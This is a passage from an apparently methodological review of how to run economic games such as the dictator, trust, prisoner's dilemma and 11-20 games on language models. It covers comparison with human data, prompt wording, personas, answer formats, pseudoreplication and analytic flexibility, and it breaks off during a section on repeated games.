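An economic game has no right answer. A model can be competent at working out who gets what, but choosing to give 25 is a matter of preference, not competence. Checks for misunderstanding should therefore test whether the model can do the game's arithmetic. Any difference that remains after those checks is in how the model chooses.

The distinction can be misused to explain away every failure. *Deflating Deflationism* sets a reasonable standard, which is that a critic of the test needs a plausible explanation of the failure that is better than the absence of the ability. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes: anthropomorphism, which is reading human tendencies into a model too easily, and what the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial, which is dismissing a capacity because it does not look human. Someone who only wants to know how an agent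 will act can set this debate aside, because an agent that misreads the payoffs in a test may misread them on the job too.

### How much each kind of match excludes

The table ranks matches between the behaviour of AI agents and people in the 100-token game by the rival explanations they rule out. It assumes that people decide as the Fehr-Schmidt model describes.

| What matches | A rival this excludes | A rival this leaves |
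|---|---|---|
| Mean gift | A machine that never gives | A machine that always gives 30 |
| Distribution of gifts | A machine that always gives 30 | A machine that says "half" 60 percent of the time |
| Response to interventions | A machine that says "half" 60 percent of the time | A stored list of the right gift for each β and each version |
| Error patterns | A stored list without mistakes | A machine that has also learned people's mistakes |
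| Internal mechanism | A machine that looks up its answers | Processes that differ only in finer detail |

The order is a rule of thumb. A match in distribution always includes a match in the mean, but a model could respond to interventions as people do and still make different mistakes. A good intervention may also rule out more possible processes than a vague resemblance in errors does. Predicting each choice from a person's own earlier choices is another kind of match, and a model can do this well without being able to produce a realistic run of choices by itself.

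Errors are informative because, unlike correct answers, they can't be explained simply by being correct. For instance, psychologists found that people who briefly memorise letters tend to confuse those that sound alike, even when they have only seen them. This is evidence that short-term memory stores sounds rather than shapes. Ku and colleagues describe how GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 percent of the time when it was 29, probably because 30 is more common in text. Such a large difference would be unlikely if GPT-4 counted as a person does, but it is plausible for a system built to predict text.

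GPT-4 also made some errors that people make. Its probability estimates for related events didn't add up, like those of someone who says the chance of rain is 60 percent and the chance of no rain is 50 percent. When the experimenters asked repeatedly about the same event, its estimates varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. This last similarity rules out few explanations, since an estimate close to 0 or 100 percent has less room to vary, whether a person or a model makes it.

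Shared errors are also weaker evidence of a shared process when the decision-maker is a language model. Language models learn from text that contains people's mistakes, so they may have picked up the mistakes without the process that causes them in people.

The same suspicion applies more strongly to a model trained on human choices. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that such a model is trained to agree with people. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for explaining the model's output with the theory that explains the human behaviour. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a match is more informative if the model could have failed to produce it. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a large network could learn that pattern as easily as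 the real one. Its success with the real pattern therefore does little to explain why human memory works as it does.

Evidence from inside a model can reveal the most about its decision process, because it can distinguish procedures whose outputs are identical. Researchers can remove or alter a component and check whether the model's choices change as they would under the proposed process. Shah and colleagues caution that the parts of a network do not correspond neatly to psychological concepts such as working memory. They also advise comparing several models, since a match in one shows only that such a system can produce the behaviour. A model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for internal evidence, because the answer can sometimes be detected in the model's internal states before it has written any reasoning.

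Whether two processes are the same is a matter of degree. Da Pelo and colleagues quote a joke by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same cat. Anyone who claims that people and a model share a process needs to say at what level of detail. In the dictator game, the claim might be only that both compare the two players' final amounts before choosing.

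### Prediction without a shared process

Many users of these models don't need any of this. The economist Milton Friedman gave them their best argument in the 1950s, when critics complained that businesspeople do not make the calculations that economic theory attributes to them. Friedman compared businesspeople to an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots very well by assuming he plays as if he knew the geometry and could instantly work out the angles. He can't, but he wouldn't be an expert unless his shots came out much as the formulas require. Friedman concluded that we should judge a theory by its predictions and not reject it because its assumptions are unrealistic.

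For language models, the argument is that someone who wants to know how customers will react to a price can check the model's forecasts directly against real customers, without studying its inner workings. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, accordingly treats simulating people and modelling their cognition as separate uses. It can even reassure a forecaster that many different processes would produce the same behaviour. If shoppers buy fewer onions at a higher price whether they choose carefully or at random, the forecaster does not need to know which they do.

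This works as long as the rival models make the same predictions. In the plain dictator game, the copying machine is a perfect stand-in for the Fehr-Schmidt group. In the tripled game, it overestimates the mean gift by at least 5 tokens, an error that nobody could detect from the original data. Friedman himself insisted on finding out where a theory works. The formula for bodies falling in a vacuum, for example, is accurate for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but useless for a feather. A forecaster who ignores process therefore has to test the model under conditions like those of the forecast, and retest it when those conditions change. Knowing the process would be one reason to trust a forecast for an untested situation, which is often where people most want one.

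*Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* uses Becker's random shoppers to examine the as-if argument, calls it "weak" in several senses, and concludes that it has harmed the design of experiments on rational choice. *Of Microfoundations* objects that if the prediction holds without assuming that shoppers are rational, this is a reason to drop the assumption.

*Of Microfoundations* also notes that when economists estimate how much a price rise hurts people from how their purchases change, the estimate is valid only if the purchases reflect what people want. A shop can use a language model to predict onion sales even if this condition fails, but a government needs it to hold if it uses the same forecast to work out how much to compensate households for a tax on onions.

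## Designing an experiment for a language model

A shop could try to forecast its onion sales by giving a language model a survey written for people and changing only the price from one prompt to the next. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tried this with 40 grocery products. They varied each price from zero to twice its normal level in steps of 20 percent, collected 50 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at every price, and put the same questions to about 1,000 Americans. In the human answers, purchases fell as prices rose, but in the model's answers they rose at first and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

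A protocol written for people can fail on a model at almost any step. Here the problem was that the instructions were incomplete.

### What the prompt leaves unsaid

Human participants in a pricing experiment already have a usual shop and some memory of what they last paid. Because the experimenter assigns prices at random, these circumstances are the same on average at every price. A language model has to make up the simulated customer's past, and it makes up one that usually goes with the price in the prompt. When Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in what the customer had paid last time and what a competing product cost, both figures rose with the price in the prompt.

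Let p be the price and u everything the prompt does not state. An experiment should estimate

Σ_u P(buy | p, u) × P(u)

but the model's answer is closer to

Σ_u P(buy | p, u) × P(u | p)

In the second formula, a change in price also changes the mix of circumstances. Suppose that half of all shops are cheap and half are expensive. At 4 dollars, 60 percent of customers buy the product in a cheap shop and 90 percent buy it in an expensive one, where everything else costs more. At 8 dollars, 10 percent buy it in a cheap shop and 60 percent in an expensive one. An experiment would find that doubling the price cuts purchases from 75 to 35 percent. A model that assigns a 90 percent probability to the shop being cheap when the price is 4 dollars, and to it being expensive when the price is 8 dollars, would predict a drop from 63 to 55 percent. This reduces the price effect from 40 percentage points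 to 8.

Gui and Toubia argue that better models will not solve this, because the prompt is ambiguous. It can be read as a question about what customers do when someone sets the price at 8 dollars, or about what they do in places where the price happens to be 8 dollars. The two questions have different answers, so no single response can be correct for both.

Stating the missing facts in the prompt helps only up to a point. Adding demographic details improved the results but did not fix them. When the prompt for Coca-Cola also gave a competitor's price, the simulated customers bought Coke if it cost no more than the competitor and never bought it if it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive than that. In another test, as Gui and Toubia expanded the customer's profile from 14 variables to 30, the error fell and then rose.

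Telling the model about the experiment worked better. The new prompt explained that the price came at random from a stated range and that each customer saw only one price. The average gap between predicted and actual purchase probabilities fell for every model tested. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very large. Fine-tuning on the human answers reduced it to 0.134, and fine-tuning with the experiment explained throughout reduced it to 0.113.

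The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers, so some of the improvement may come from the role. The prompt suits experiments that predict human choices, but not tests of an agent that will buy groceries, because it asks for a forecast about other people instead of the agent's own choice. A tester would do better to give the agent the facts it will have on the job, such as the other prices on the shelf.

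### Wording

A prompt's wording can affect a model's choice even when the prompt states every relevant fact. Dong and colleagues wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games, keeping the payoffs the same. They fitted a regression that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs under some descriptions, then applied it to a new one. They compared the results with those of a regression fitted to the new description itself, using a distance from 0 (no difference) to 1. The distance averaged 0.05 for lotteries and about 0.2 for the beauty contest, but 0.53 for the dictator and trust games. A pattern found under one description of a dictator game may therefore be a poor guide to a model's choices under another.

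Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326. It helped most in games with an explicit payoff table, but in the ultimatum game it increased the distance by about a fifth. Social stories seem to be the main source of instability. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models favour equal splits in games like the dictator game, but these preferences shift when the prompt hides the social context.

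An experiment should test several wordings of the same task. Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral versions of their dictator game and ran each ten times. They also varied the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before the user's message. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" mostly changed little, but the long one that DeepSeek uses for its own chatbot made several other companies' models more generous too. An evaluator should therefore test an agent with the system prompt it will have in use. In repeated games, the experimenter must also choose how to present the earlier rounds. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) varies both that format and the framing of a prisoner's dilemma while keeping the payoffs fixed.

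### Personas and stakes

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) recommend giving a model no persona unless the persona is part of the research question, just as experimenters rarely assign personas to human participants. In their games, adding a persona significantly changed the average choice in 36 percent of comparisons, and occupations had more effect than traits such as age or gender. They also warn that a persona may reflect outsiders' descriptions of a group, because people seldom state their own demographics in the training text.

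Stakes are harder to carry over, since nobody can pay the model. Wang and colleagues suggest stating the payment rule from the human experiment anyway, so that the instructions match. That does not make the model respond to money as people do. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared ten models with human proposers. Four models were consistently more generous than people and two were consistently less generous. Whether the other four were more or less generous depended on the size of the stakes. An experimenter who tested only one amount could have wrongly concluded that any of those four was consistently more or less generous than people. Testing several amounts and reporting the results for each avoids this.

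### Answer format and order

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of answer formats, on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each round of their first experiment, the model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, only one of which would pay out. In a variant, it divided the points between itself and another player. The exchange rates changed over 25 rounds. The researchers then calculated a consistency score, which is 1 if a single set of preferences could explain all the choices and lower if the choices contradict each other. Economists call this kind of consistency "rationality", and a consistently generous player can score as high as a selfish one.

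Normally the model answered one round at a time, could answer with any division, and had the earlier rounds in the conversation. Wang and colleagues changed one feature at a time, either replacing the free answer with a menu of 21 divisions or putting all 25 rounds into a single prompt. Each model completed the 25 rounds 100 times per condition.

| Average score (risk / sharing) | Free answers | Multiple choice | All rounds in one prompt |
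|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 1.000 / 0.996 | 0.999 / 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 0.994 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.853 / 0.936 | 0.841 / 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.902 / 0.916 | 0.739 / 0.889 |

The menu made the two small models less rational. Its coarse 5-point steps cannot fully explain this, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose from the same menu and stayed consistent.

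The second experiment compared free answers with choices from a menu in the dictator game, both roles in the ultimatum game, the public goods game and a game about risk. Across four models and five roles, the average choice changed significantly in 11 of the 20 comparisons, and every model was affected, including the larger ones. Even a consistent model can therefore give a different amount when it has to pick from a list. Wang and colleagues advise using free answers wherever the task allows them.

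If people also react to menus, removing the menu from only the model's version would spoil the comparison. Gai (2026) set out to test both format changes on 500 people in a trial registered as *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, the same title as the paper.

When a task includes a list of options, their order and labels can affect the model's answer. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) cites moral judgements that changed when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". As is usual in human research, the program shuffles the options and labels in every run. It also records the order, so that the analysis can check whether the model tends to choose, for example, the first option.

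### Settings and exclusions

Wang and colleagues found that temperatures between 0 and 1 had no effect on their consistency scores, and they recommend using the provider's default. Temperature may still affect other measures, so rerunning a result at a second temperature is worthwhile. The model version matters more, because a provider can change the model behind a name without notice. Lin advises recording the exact version, the date and all settings, and keeping the full prompts and raw replies. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a replication failed because the study was flawed or because the model had changed.

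Models also refuse to answer or reply in the wrong format. Most researchers drop such replies and keep sampling until they have enough, but of the 12 published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only four reported how many replies they dropped. Dropping replies can bias a comparison between conditions. If a model refuses mainly when the selfish option sounds cruel, the remaining answers in that condition are not a random sample of its runs. Researchers should report the share of invalid replies in each condition and, when a second model extracts the answers, check a sample of them by hand.

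### Experiments the model has read about

Textbooks describe the famous experiments and their results in detail, so a model may repeat the known result. It may also infer that it is in an experiment and play the part of a participant.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tries to separate these possibilities. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, participants judged which of several lines matched another after hearing a group of actors all give the same wrong answer. About a third of participants' answers followed the group. The study gave models a text version of the task, with and without a sentence identifying it as a replication of Asch's experiment. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed without that sentence, but conformed 83.3 percent of the time with it. In some of those replies, it stated the correct answer before giving the group's wrong one. The sentence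 had no effect on two Llama models.

An experimenter who had used only the labelled version might have reported that gpt-oss-120B responds to social pressure as people do. The result looks more like a model acting out a known experiment, but the word "conformity" may also have worked as an instruction. The study did not try a wrong label, which would help to distinguish these explanations. The result still shows why explaining the experiment to a model can ruin a test of the model's own behaviour, even though it improved Gui and Toubia's forecasts of people.

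The study also replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols. When the prompt described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2 percent of trials with the textbook lines but in only 3.8 percent with the symbols, which is consistent with it recalling the original experiment. For gpt-oss-120B the figures were 96.7 and 85.8 percent, so most of its conformity did not depend on familiar material. Lin describes an older case in which GPT-4's accuracy on a test of false beliefs fell from 97.5 percent to zero when an object was placed on a box instead of in it.

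New cover stories are a useful check, but a model can still use some of what it has learned about an experiment. People tend to prefer a sure option when a choice is worded as lives saved, and a gamble when it is worded as lives lost. When gpt-oss-120B was told it was in a study of this framing effect, it showed a larger effect in invented stories than in the textbook one. It cannot have been repeating a remembered percentage, but it may have learned the rule that the wording is supposed to change the choice.

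Researchers can also avoid famous experiments, which models are more likely to have memorised. For this reason, *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) uses a more recent game instead of a classic such as the beauty contest.

Another check is to alter the payoffs. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma (10, 6, 2 and 0) by a constant. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which are less familiar numbers but keep the incentives the same. A change in behaviour would suggest that the numbers themselves matter. Changing the incentives, as in the tripled dictator game, instead tests whether the model follows a fixed rule.

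### Why 1,000 runs are not 1,000 participants

A program can collect 1,000 gifts in an afternoon. If it sends the same prompt in a fresh conversation each time, the gifts are independent draws from one model's distribution, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) acknowledges. They give a precise estimate of how this model answers this prompt. But most conclusions are about more than one prompt, and these gifts don't show how much the answer would differ with another prompt or another model.

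Lin distinguishes the unit of observation, a single reply, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing the researcher samples or changes independently. The experimental unit is the wording in a comparison of wordings, the model in a comparison of models, and the conversation when one long conversation contains many questions. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws the conclusion. Counting replies as if they were participants, known as pseudoreplication, makes results look far more certain than they are.

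Suppose a researcher uses m wordings with n runs each. If the average gift varies between wordings with standard deviation σ_b, and single gifts vary around their wording's average with standard deviation σ_w, the standard error of the overall average is

SE = √(σ_b² / m + σ_w² / (m × n))

If the standard deviation is 10 tokens between wordings (σ_b) and 5 tokens between runs of the same wording (σ_w), an experiment with 10 wordings and 100 runs of each has a standard error of about 3.2 tokens. Treating the 1,000 replies as 1,000 people would understate it as 0.35, a ninth of that. Ten times as many runs of the same wordings would still leave the standard error at about 3.2, but 40 wordings with 25 runs each would reduce it to 1.6 with the same total number of replies.

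The simplest correct analysis averages the runs for each wording and treats each average as one data point. Multilevel models keep the individual replies and account for the grouping, but Lin suggests around 20 groups before relying on them. With fewer than five language models, he would describe only those and not generalise to others. The same limit applies to Wang and colleagues' findings on answer format. Their 100 runs per condition are enough to show that these prompts produced different answers, but not that menus in general would have the same effect.

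### Many defensible settings

An experimenter who follows all this advice must still choose between options that may be equally reasonable. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices matter when models simulate survey respondents. He started with 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on feelings towards Black and white Americans. Their scores on the two had a correlation of 0.26. He then simulated the same people in 252 ways, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information, and whether the questions came together or separately.

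The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so researchers using settings that a reviewer would accept could have reported anything from a clear negative relationship to a strong positive one. The most accurate simulation gave a correlation of 0.24 at temperature 1, but with the other settings unchanged, the correlation was 0.00 at temperature 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Settings that did well on one measure often did badly on another, so no settings were best overall.

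Some of this spread is chance, since 85 people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. When Cummins split the human sample in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulated correlations typically differed from the human ones by 0.26. This makes the simulations' errors look less serious, but it also shows that the human benchmark was weak. Randomness in the replies is not the main explanation for the spread, because the simulations at temperature 0 covered the same range, from −0.40 to 0.78.

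Cummins found a similar problem in a well-known published result. Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 reproduced the pattern of relationships among the answers in a US election survey, with a correlation of 0.72 between the simulated and human patterns. Cummins tried 66 variants on 500 of the respondents. The 53 variants that produced usable data had correlations from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, lower than the original result.

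Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For a simulation, Cummins wants the plan to state the intended use, the human data for comparison and the measure of success. Lin adds that it should name one or a few main comparisons, correct for testing more than one, and label everything else exploratory. This stops a researcher from trying 252 settings and presenting the best one as the plan, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen setting is a good one. Preregistration is also easier to evade here than in human research, because anyone can run a model for a few dollars before registering. Lin therefore asks researchers to disclose the prompts they tried and abandoned.

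Cummins also recommends showing the results for all reasonable settings in a specification curve. If researchers have to pick one setting, he advises choosing it on one part of the human data and testing it on the rest. When he did this with the 85 people, the chosen setting gave a correlation that differed from the human one by 0.003 in the first half of the data and by 0.381 in the second. In the larger election survey, the chosen setting's correlation with the human pattern fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

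### A minimal dictator game

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent's generosity depends on how much a gift is worth to the recipient. The agent has 140 tokens. The recipient gets one token for each token given in the first condition and three in the second. An agent that equalises the final amounts gives 70 tokens in the first condition and 35 in the second, while an agent that always gives half gives 70 in both. The unusual total of 140 also exposes an agent that answers "50" out of habit.

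| Step | Choice |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 20 new cover stories, each used in both conditions, none naming the game |
| Unstated facts | Every story says who the recipient is and that the two will not meet again |
| Persona | None; the system prompt is the one the agent will have in use |
| Stakes | Tokens with a stated value, the same in all stories |
| Answer | Any whole number from 0 to 140 |
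| Order | Half of the stories mention the recipient's payoff first |
| Runs | 20 fresh conversations per story and condition, 800 in total |
| Settings | Fixed model version, default temperature, dates and raw replies saved |
| Exclusions | Replies without a valid number, counted separately for each condition |

Before the main run, the evaluator checks in separate conversations that the agent can work out the final amounts, and rewrites any story the agent usually gets wrong. The evaluator tests prompts only on spare stories, then registers the 20 final ones and the analysis. In a smaller extra run, the evaluator adds the words "dictator game" to each story to see whether the name changes how much the agent gives.

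For the analysis, the evaluator averages the 20 gifts for each story and condition, and subtracts the average in the first condition from the average in the second. This leaves 20 differences, one per story, and they are the data. An agent that always gives half would produce differences of 0, and one that equalises final amounts would produce −35. If the mean difference is −21 with a standard deviation of 17.6, the 95 percent confidence interval is

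−21 ± 2.09 × 17.6 / √20

or about −29 to −13. This seems to rule out both rules and suggest an agent that makes some compromise between them. But exactly these figures would also result if the agent equalised the amounts in 12 stories and gave half in the other 8, so the evaluator should report all 20 differences along with the mean.

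## Games of giving, trust and strategy

An experimenter can also vary many features of a game at once and use a regression to separate their effects. Ma did this with the dictator game in 2024, on ten models that newer ones have since replaced. He compared the effects with those other researchers had found in people, and concluded that the models do not decide as people do. Around the same time, other studies reported close matches. The studies disagree partly because they tested different models and partly because they counted different things as a match.

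### Ma's dictator games

Each trial began with a random persona, which included an age between 20 and 60, sex, education, marital status, household income, occupation and one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The program also drew a stake between 10 and 100 dollars and described the recipient as a stranger, a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards, or a friend. With a stake of 100 dollars, both players started with 100 dollars and the dictator received 100 more. In the "give" version, the dictator could pass on any part of the extra money. In the "take" version, the dictator could also take up to 100 dollars from the recipient.

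Ma ran 10,000 such trials on each model. The model had to report the transfer, a reason for it, and what each player ended up with. Ma used the final amounts to check the arithmetic. For example, a dictator who takes 20 dollars should finish with 220 and leave the recipient with 80. Ma kept only the trials that passed, which left 9,633 for Llama 3.1 70B but 535 for Qwen2.5 7B.

He then fitted a regression for each model:

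share transferred = b₀ + b₁ × female + b₂ × education + b₃ × friend + …

If b₁ is 0.02, female personas give two percentage points more of the stake than male ones, other things being equal. Ma compared only the direction of each effect with the direction found in human studies. Women usually give more than men in dictator games, so a significantly positive b₁ counted as a match and a significantly negative one as a mismatch. He examined 14 factors, but a model could match on at most 12, because human studies disagree about the effect of income and people have no temperature setting.

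| Model | Valid trials out of 10,000 | Matches out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9,633 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9,561 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,997 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 8,271 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,442 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4,582 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,020 | 8 |
| Phi-3 14B | 2,980 | 6 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 773 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 535 | 1 |

Like people, GPT-4o gave more to strangers whom the dictator would meet later, and less when the dictator could also take from them. It gave a larger share when the stakes were higher, whereas people give a smaller share. The other nine factors had no significant effect. In a second set of trials, Ma asked the models to predict what a person with the given profile would do. Llama 3.1 405B again matched the human pattern on ten factors, and GPT-4o matched it on four.

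Ma's regressions can't support his strong conclusion that the models are "unable to capture the internal processes of human decision-making". No people played his version of the game, so he took the expected direction of each factor's effect from a literature review, and some of these expectations have weak support. For marriage, he relied on research about charitable giving and social connectedness. For personality, he translated results from a different test into Myers-Briggs types. He expected extraverts to give more, although one of the studies he cites found no relation between extraversion and helping others. Real people playing Ma's game might not have matched his expectations on all 12 factors either.

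The missing effects are also hard to interpret. The two models with the fewest valid trials had one match between them, perhaps only because a few hundred trials are too few to detect small effects. That does not explain the result for GPT-4o, which had over 9,500 valid trials and did not respond to most of the persona. Ma suggests that this may come from efforts to remove stereotypes from large models. If so, GPT-4o scored lower for behaviour its developer may have wanted, such as treating men and women alike.

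Ma's regressions show that giving a model a persona does not reliably make it give the way people who fit that persona do. Even a match on all 12 factors would not have identified the process behind the gifts. He also analysed the wording of the models' stated reasons, which is a separate kind of evidence.

### The narrow spread of answers

A more robust result in Ma's data is that most of the models nearly always gave either nothing or half, even though the personas, stakes and recipients all varied at random. In Engel's meta-study of human dictator games, 36 percent of people gave nothing, 17 percent gave half, 5 percent gave everything and about 42 percent gave some other amount. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to this variety but did not match it.

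The spread of gifts in a group has two parts:

Var(gifts) = variance between people's average gifts + average variance of each person's gifts

Sending one prompt to one model many times produces only the variation within a single respondent's answers. Personas are supposed to add the differences between people, by making the model act as a generous person in one trial and a stingy one in the next. In Ma's experiment, personas did more to move the models between two popular answers than to produce new ones.

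Other researchers had noticed this narrowness before. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Aher and colleagues (2023) of the "wisdom of crowds". When people estimate a quantity, their errors partly cancel out, so the average is often better than most of the individual guesses. GPT-4 often gave the exact answer every time it was asked. These answers were more accurate than the crowd's but useless for simulating a crowd, because they contained no errors to cancel.

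A model that answers consistently under one prompt can still be unpredictable under another. Einwiller and colleagues varied the amount and the unit in their dictator games, with units including several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice. The DeepSeek and Claude models they tested stayed close to an equal split in every version. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt said "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin", and became more generous as the amounts rose, while people become less so. Each model extracted the numbers from its own replies, so some of the differences between models may come from how accurately they did this. This is less likely to explain why so many of them gave exactly half.

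### Studies that found a match

In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), Mei, Xie and colleagues compared single choices made by GPT-4 and by people. According to Cera Palatsi and colleagues, GPT-4 passed in most games. In the trust game it was noticeably more trusting and generous than people, and it avoided the option of sending nothing, which people often choose. In the prisoner's dilemma it cooperated more than the median person.

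These results are compatible with Ma's, because the test rewards typical choices and does not penalise a narrow spread.

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behaviors?* (2024), Chengxing Xie and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, that agents built on GPT-4 behaved much like people in trust games. But their evidence was mainly about how trust responds to conditions such as the risk of losing the money or the prospect of getting some back. A model can send more money than people do on average and still send less when the risk goes up, so both studies may be right about GPT-4.

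Cera Palatsi and colleagues report the best match with a whole set of human data. The human participants were more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in 2014, who played for lottery tickets. In each game, two players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each got 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got S points and the other got T. The experimenters varied S from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, giving 121 games. With S = 2 and T = 13, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. With S = 9 and T = 6, cooperating always earns more.

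The researchers ran each game 20 times on three small open models, without giving them personas. Llama-3.1-8B's cooperation rates correlated with people's at 0.89. The rates at the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone, correlated with people's at only 0.78. Qwen2.5-7B's rates were much closer to the equilibrium than to people's, and Mistral-7B's were not very close to either.

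Llama matched people less closely than the correlation suggests. The mean squared difference between Llama's cooperation rates and people's was 0.031. Taking the square root gives a typical error of about 18 percentage points per game, compared with 31 for the equilibrium. Part of Llama's error is chance, since 20 runs give only a rough estimate of a cooperation rate.

The match also depended heavily on the procedure. When the researchers asked for a one-letter answer, Llama cooperated almost at random. The human-like pattern appeared after they made it reason through prescribed steps and used a second model to discard replies with mistakes or contradictions. They had also rewritten the instructions several times until the answers seemed plausible, for instance by stressing that there was only one round. These changes are sensible, but 0.89 is the result for the best of three models after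 a lot of tuning.

A fairer test would use games that nobody has played. Cera Palatsi and colleagues therefore extended the ranges of S and T to 20, which adds 320 games. They also registered the design of a human experiment to compare Llama's predictions with those of the equilibrium. In the new games, Llama mostly cooperates when S is at least as large as T. People had not yet played these games when the paper was published, so the predictions remain untested.

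Even if the predictions succeed, they will concern groups and not individuals. The original experimenters had explained their human data with five types of player:

| Type | Share of people | Cooperates when |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | T is below 10 |
| Pessimist | 21% | S is above 5 |
| Envious | 30% | S is at least as large as T |
| Trustful | 17% | Always |
| Undefined | 12% | At random |

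In the prisoner's dilemma with S = 2 and T = 13, only the trustful players and about half of the undefined ones cooperate, so the overall cooperation rate is 23 percent. With S = 9 and T = 6, everyone cooperates except half of the undefined players, and the rate is 94 percent. A single model that cooperated with these probabilities would reproduce both rates without behaving like any individual player.

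This also helps explain why the study found a good match where Ma did not. With only two options, the cooperation rate determines the whole distribution of choices in a game, so a model that gets the average right also gets the spread right. In a dictator game, a model can get the average right but the spread wrong, for example by giving the same amount every time.

### How many steps ahead

In strategic games, the best choice depends on what the other player will do. Economists use level-k models to describe how far a player thinks ahead. A level-0 player follows a simple impulse without considering anyone else. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on.

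The 11-20 money request game makes these levels easy to see. Two players each ask for a whole amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A player who ignores the other asks for 20, the largest guaranteed amount. A level-1 player expects this and asks for 19, which pays 39 with the bonus. A level-2 player asks for 18, and a level-3 player asks for 17.

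The average payoff from asking for x is

x + 20 × P(the other player asks for x + 1)

In equilibrium, players randomise so that every amount they use pays the same, which here is 20. For example, 19 pays 19 + 20 × 0.05 = 20 if the other player asks for 20 in 5 percent of cases. The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, who introduced the game in 2012, found that people play quite differently:

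| Request | 11-14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| People | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |

About three-quarters of people asked for 17, 18 or 19, which fits one to three steps of reasoning. In equilibrium, half of players would ask for 15 or 16, but hardly any people did.

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (PNAS, 2025), Gao and colleagues had many language models play this game. Nearly all the methods they tried failed to reproduce the distribution of human responses. The failures had various causes that were hard to predict, including the language of the prompt, the role assigned to the model and the model's safeguards.

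A model that fails in this way may still reason well, because a good player can be a poor proxy for people, as in the beauty contest. Against the people in the table, the best request is 17, which pays 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 on average. A model that always asked for 17 would miss the human mixture of shallow and deeper reasoners, as would one that worked out the equilibrium and played it. Too little variation in a model's answers matters most in a game like this.

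### Repeated games

In a repeated game, each player can respond to what the other did before. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had several models play such games with each other, with simple programmed strategies and with people. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-4 kept defecting after the other player had defected just once.

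The models did worse at coordination. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. If they play repeatedly, they can take turns, so that each gets their favourite half the time. GPT-4 failed to follow a partner who alternated. Its play changed when Akata and colleagues gave it more information about the other player, or asked it to predict that player's move before choosing its own.

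GPT-4 is now an old model. In a much larger comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In his prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 points and mutual defection pays each 1. A lone defector gets 5, and the other player gets nothing. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds in advance.

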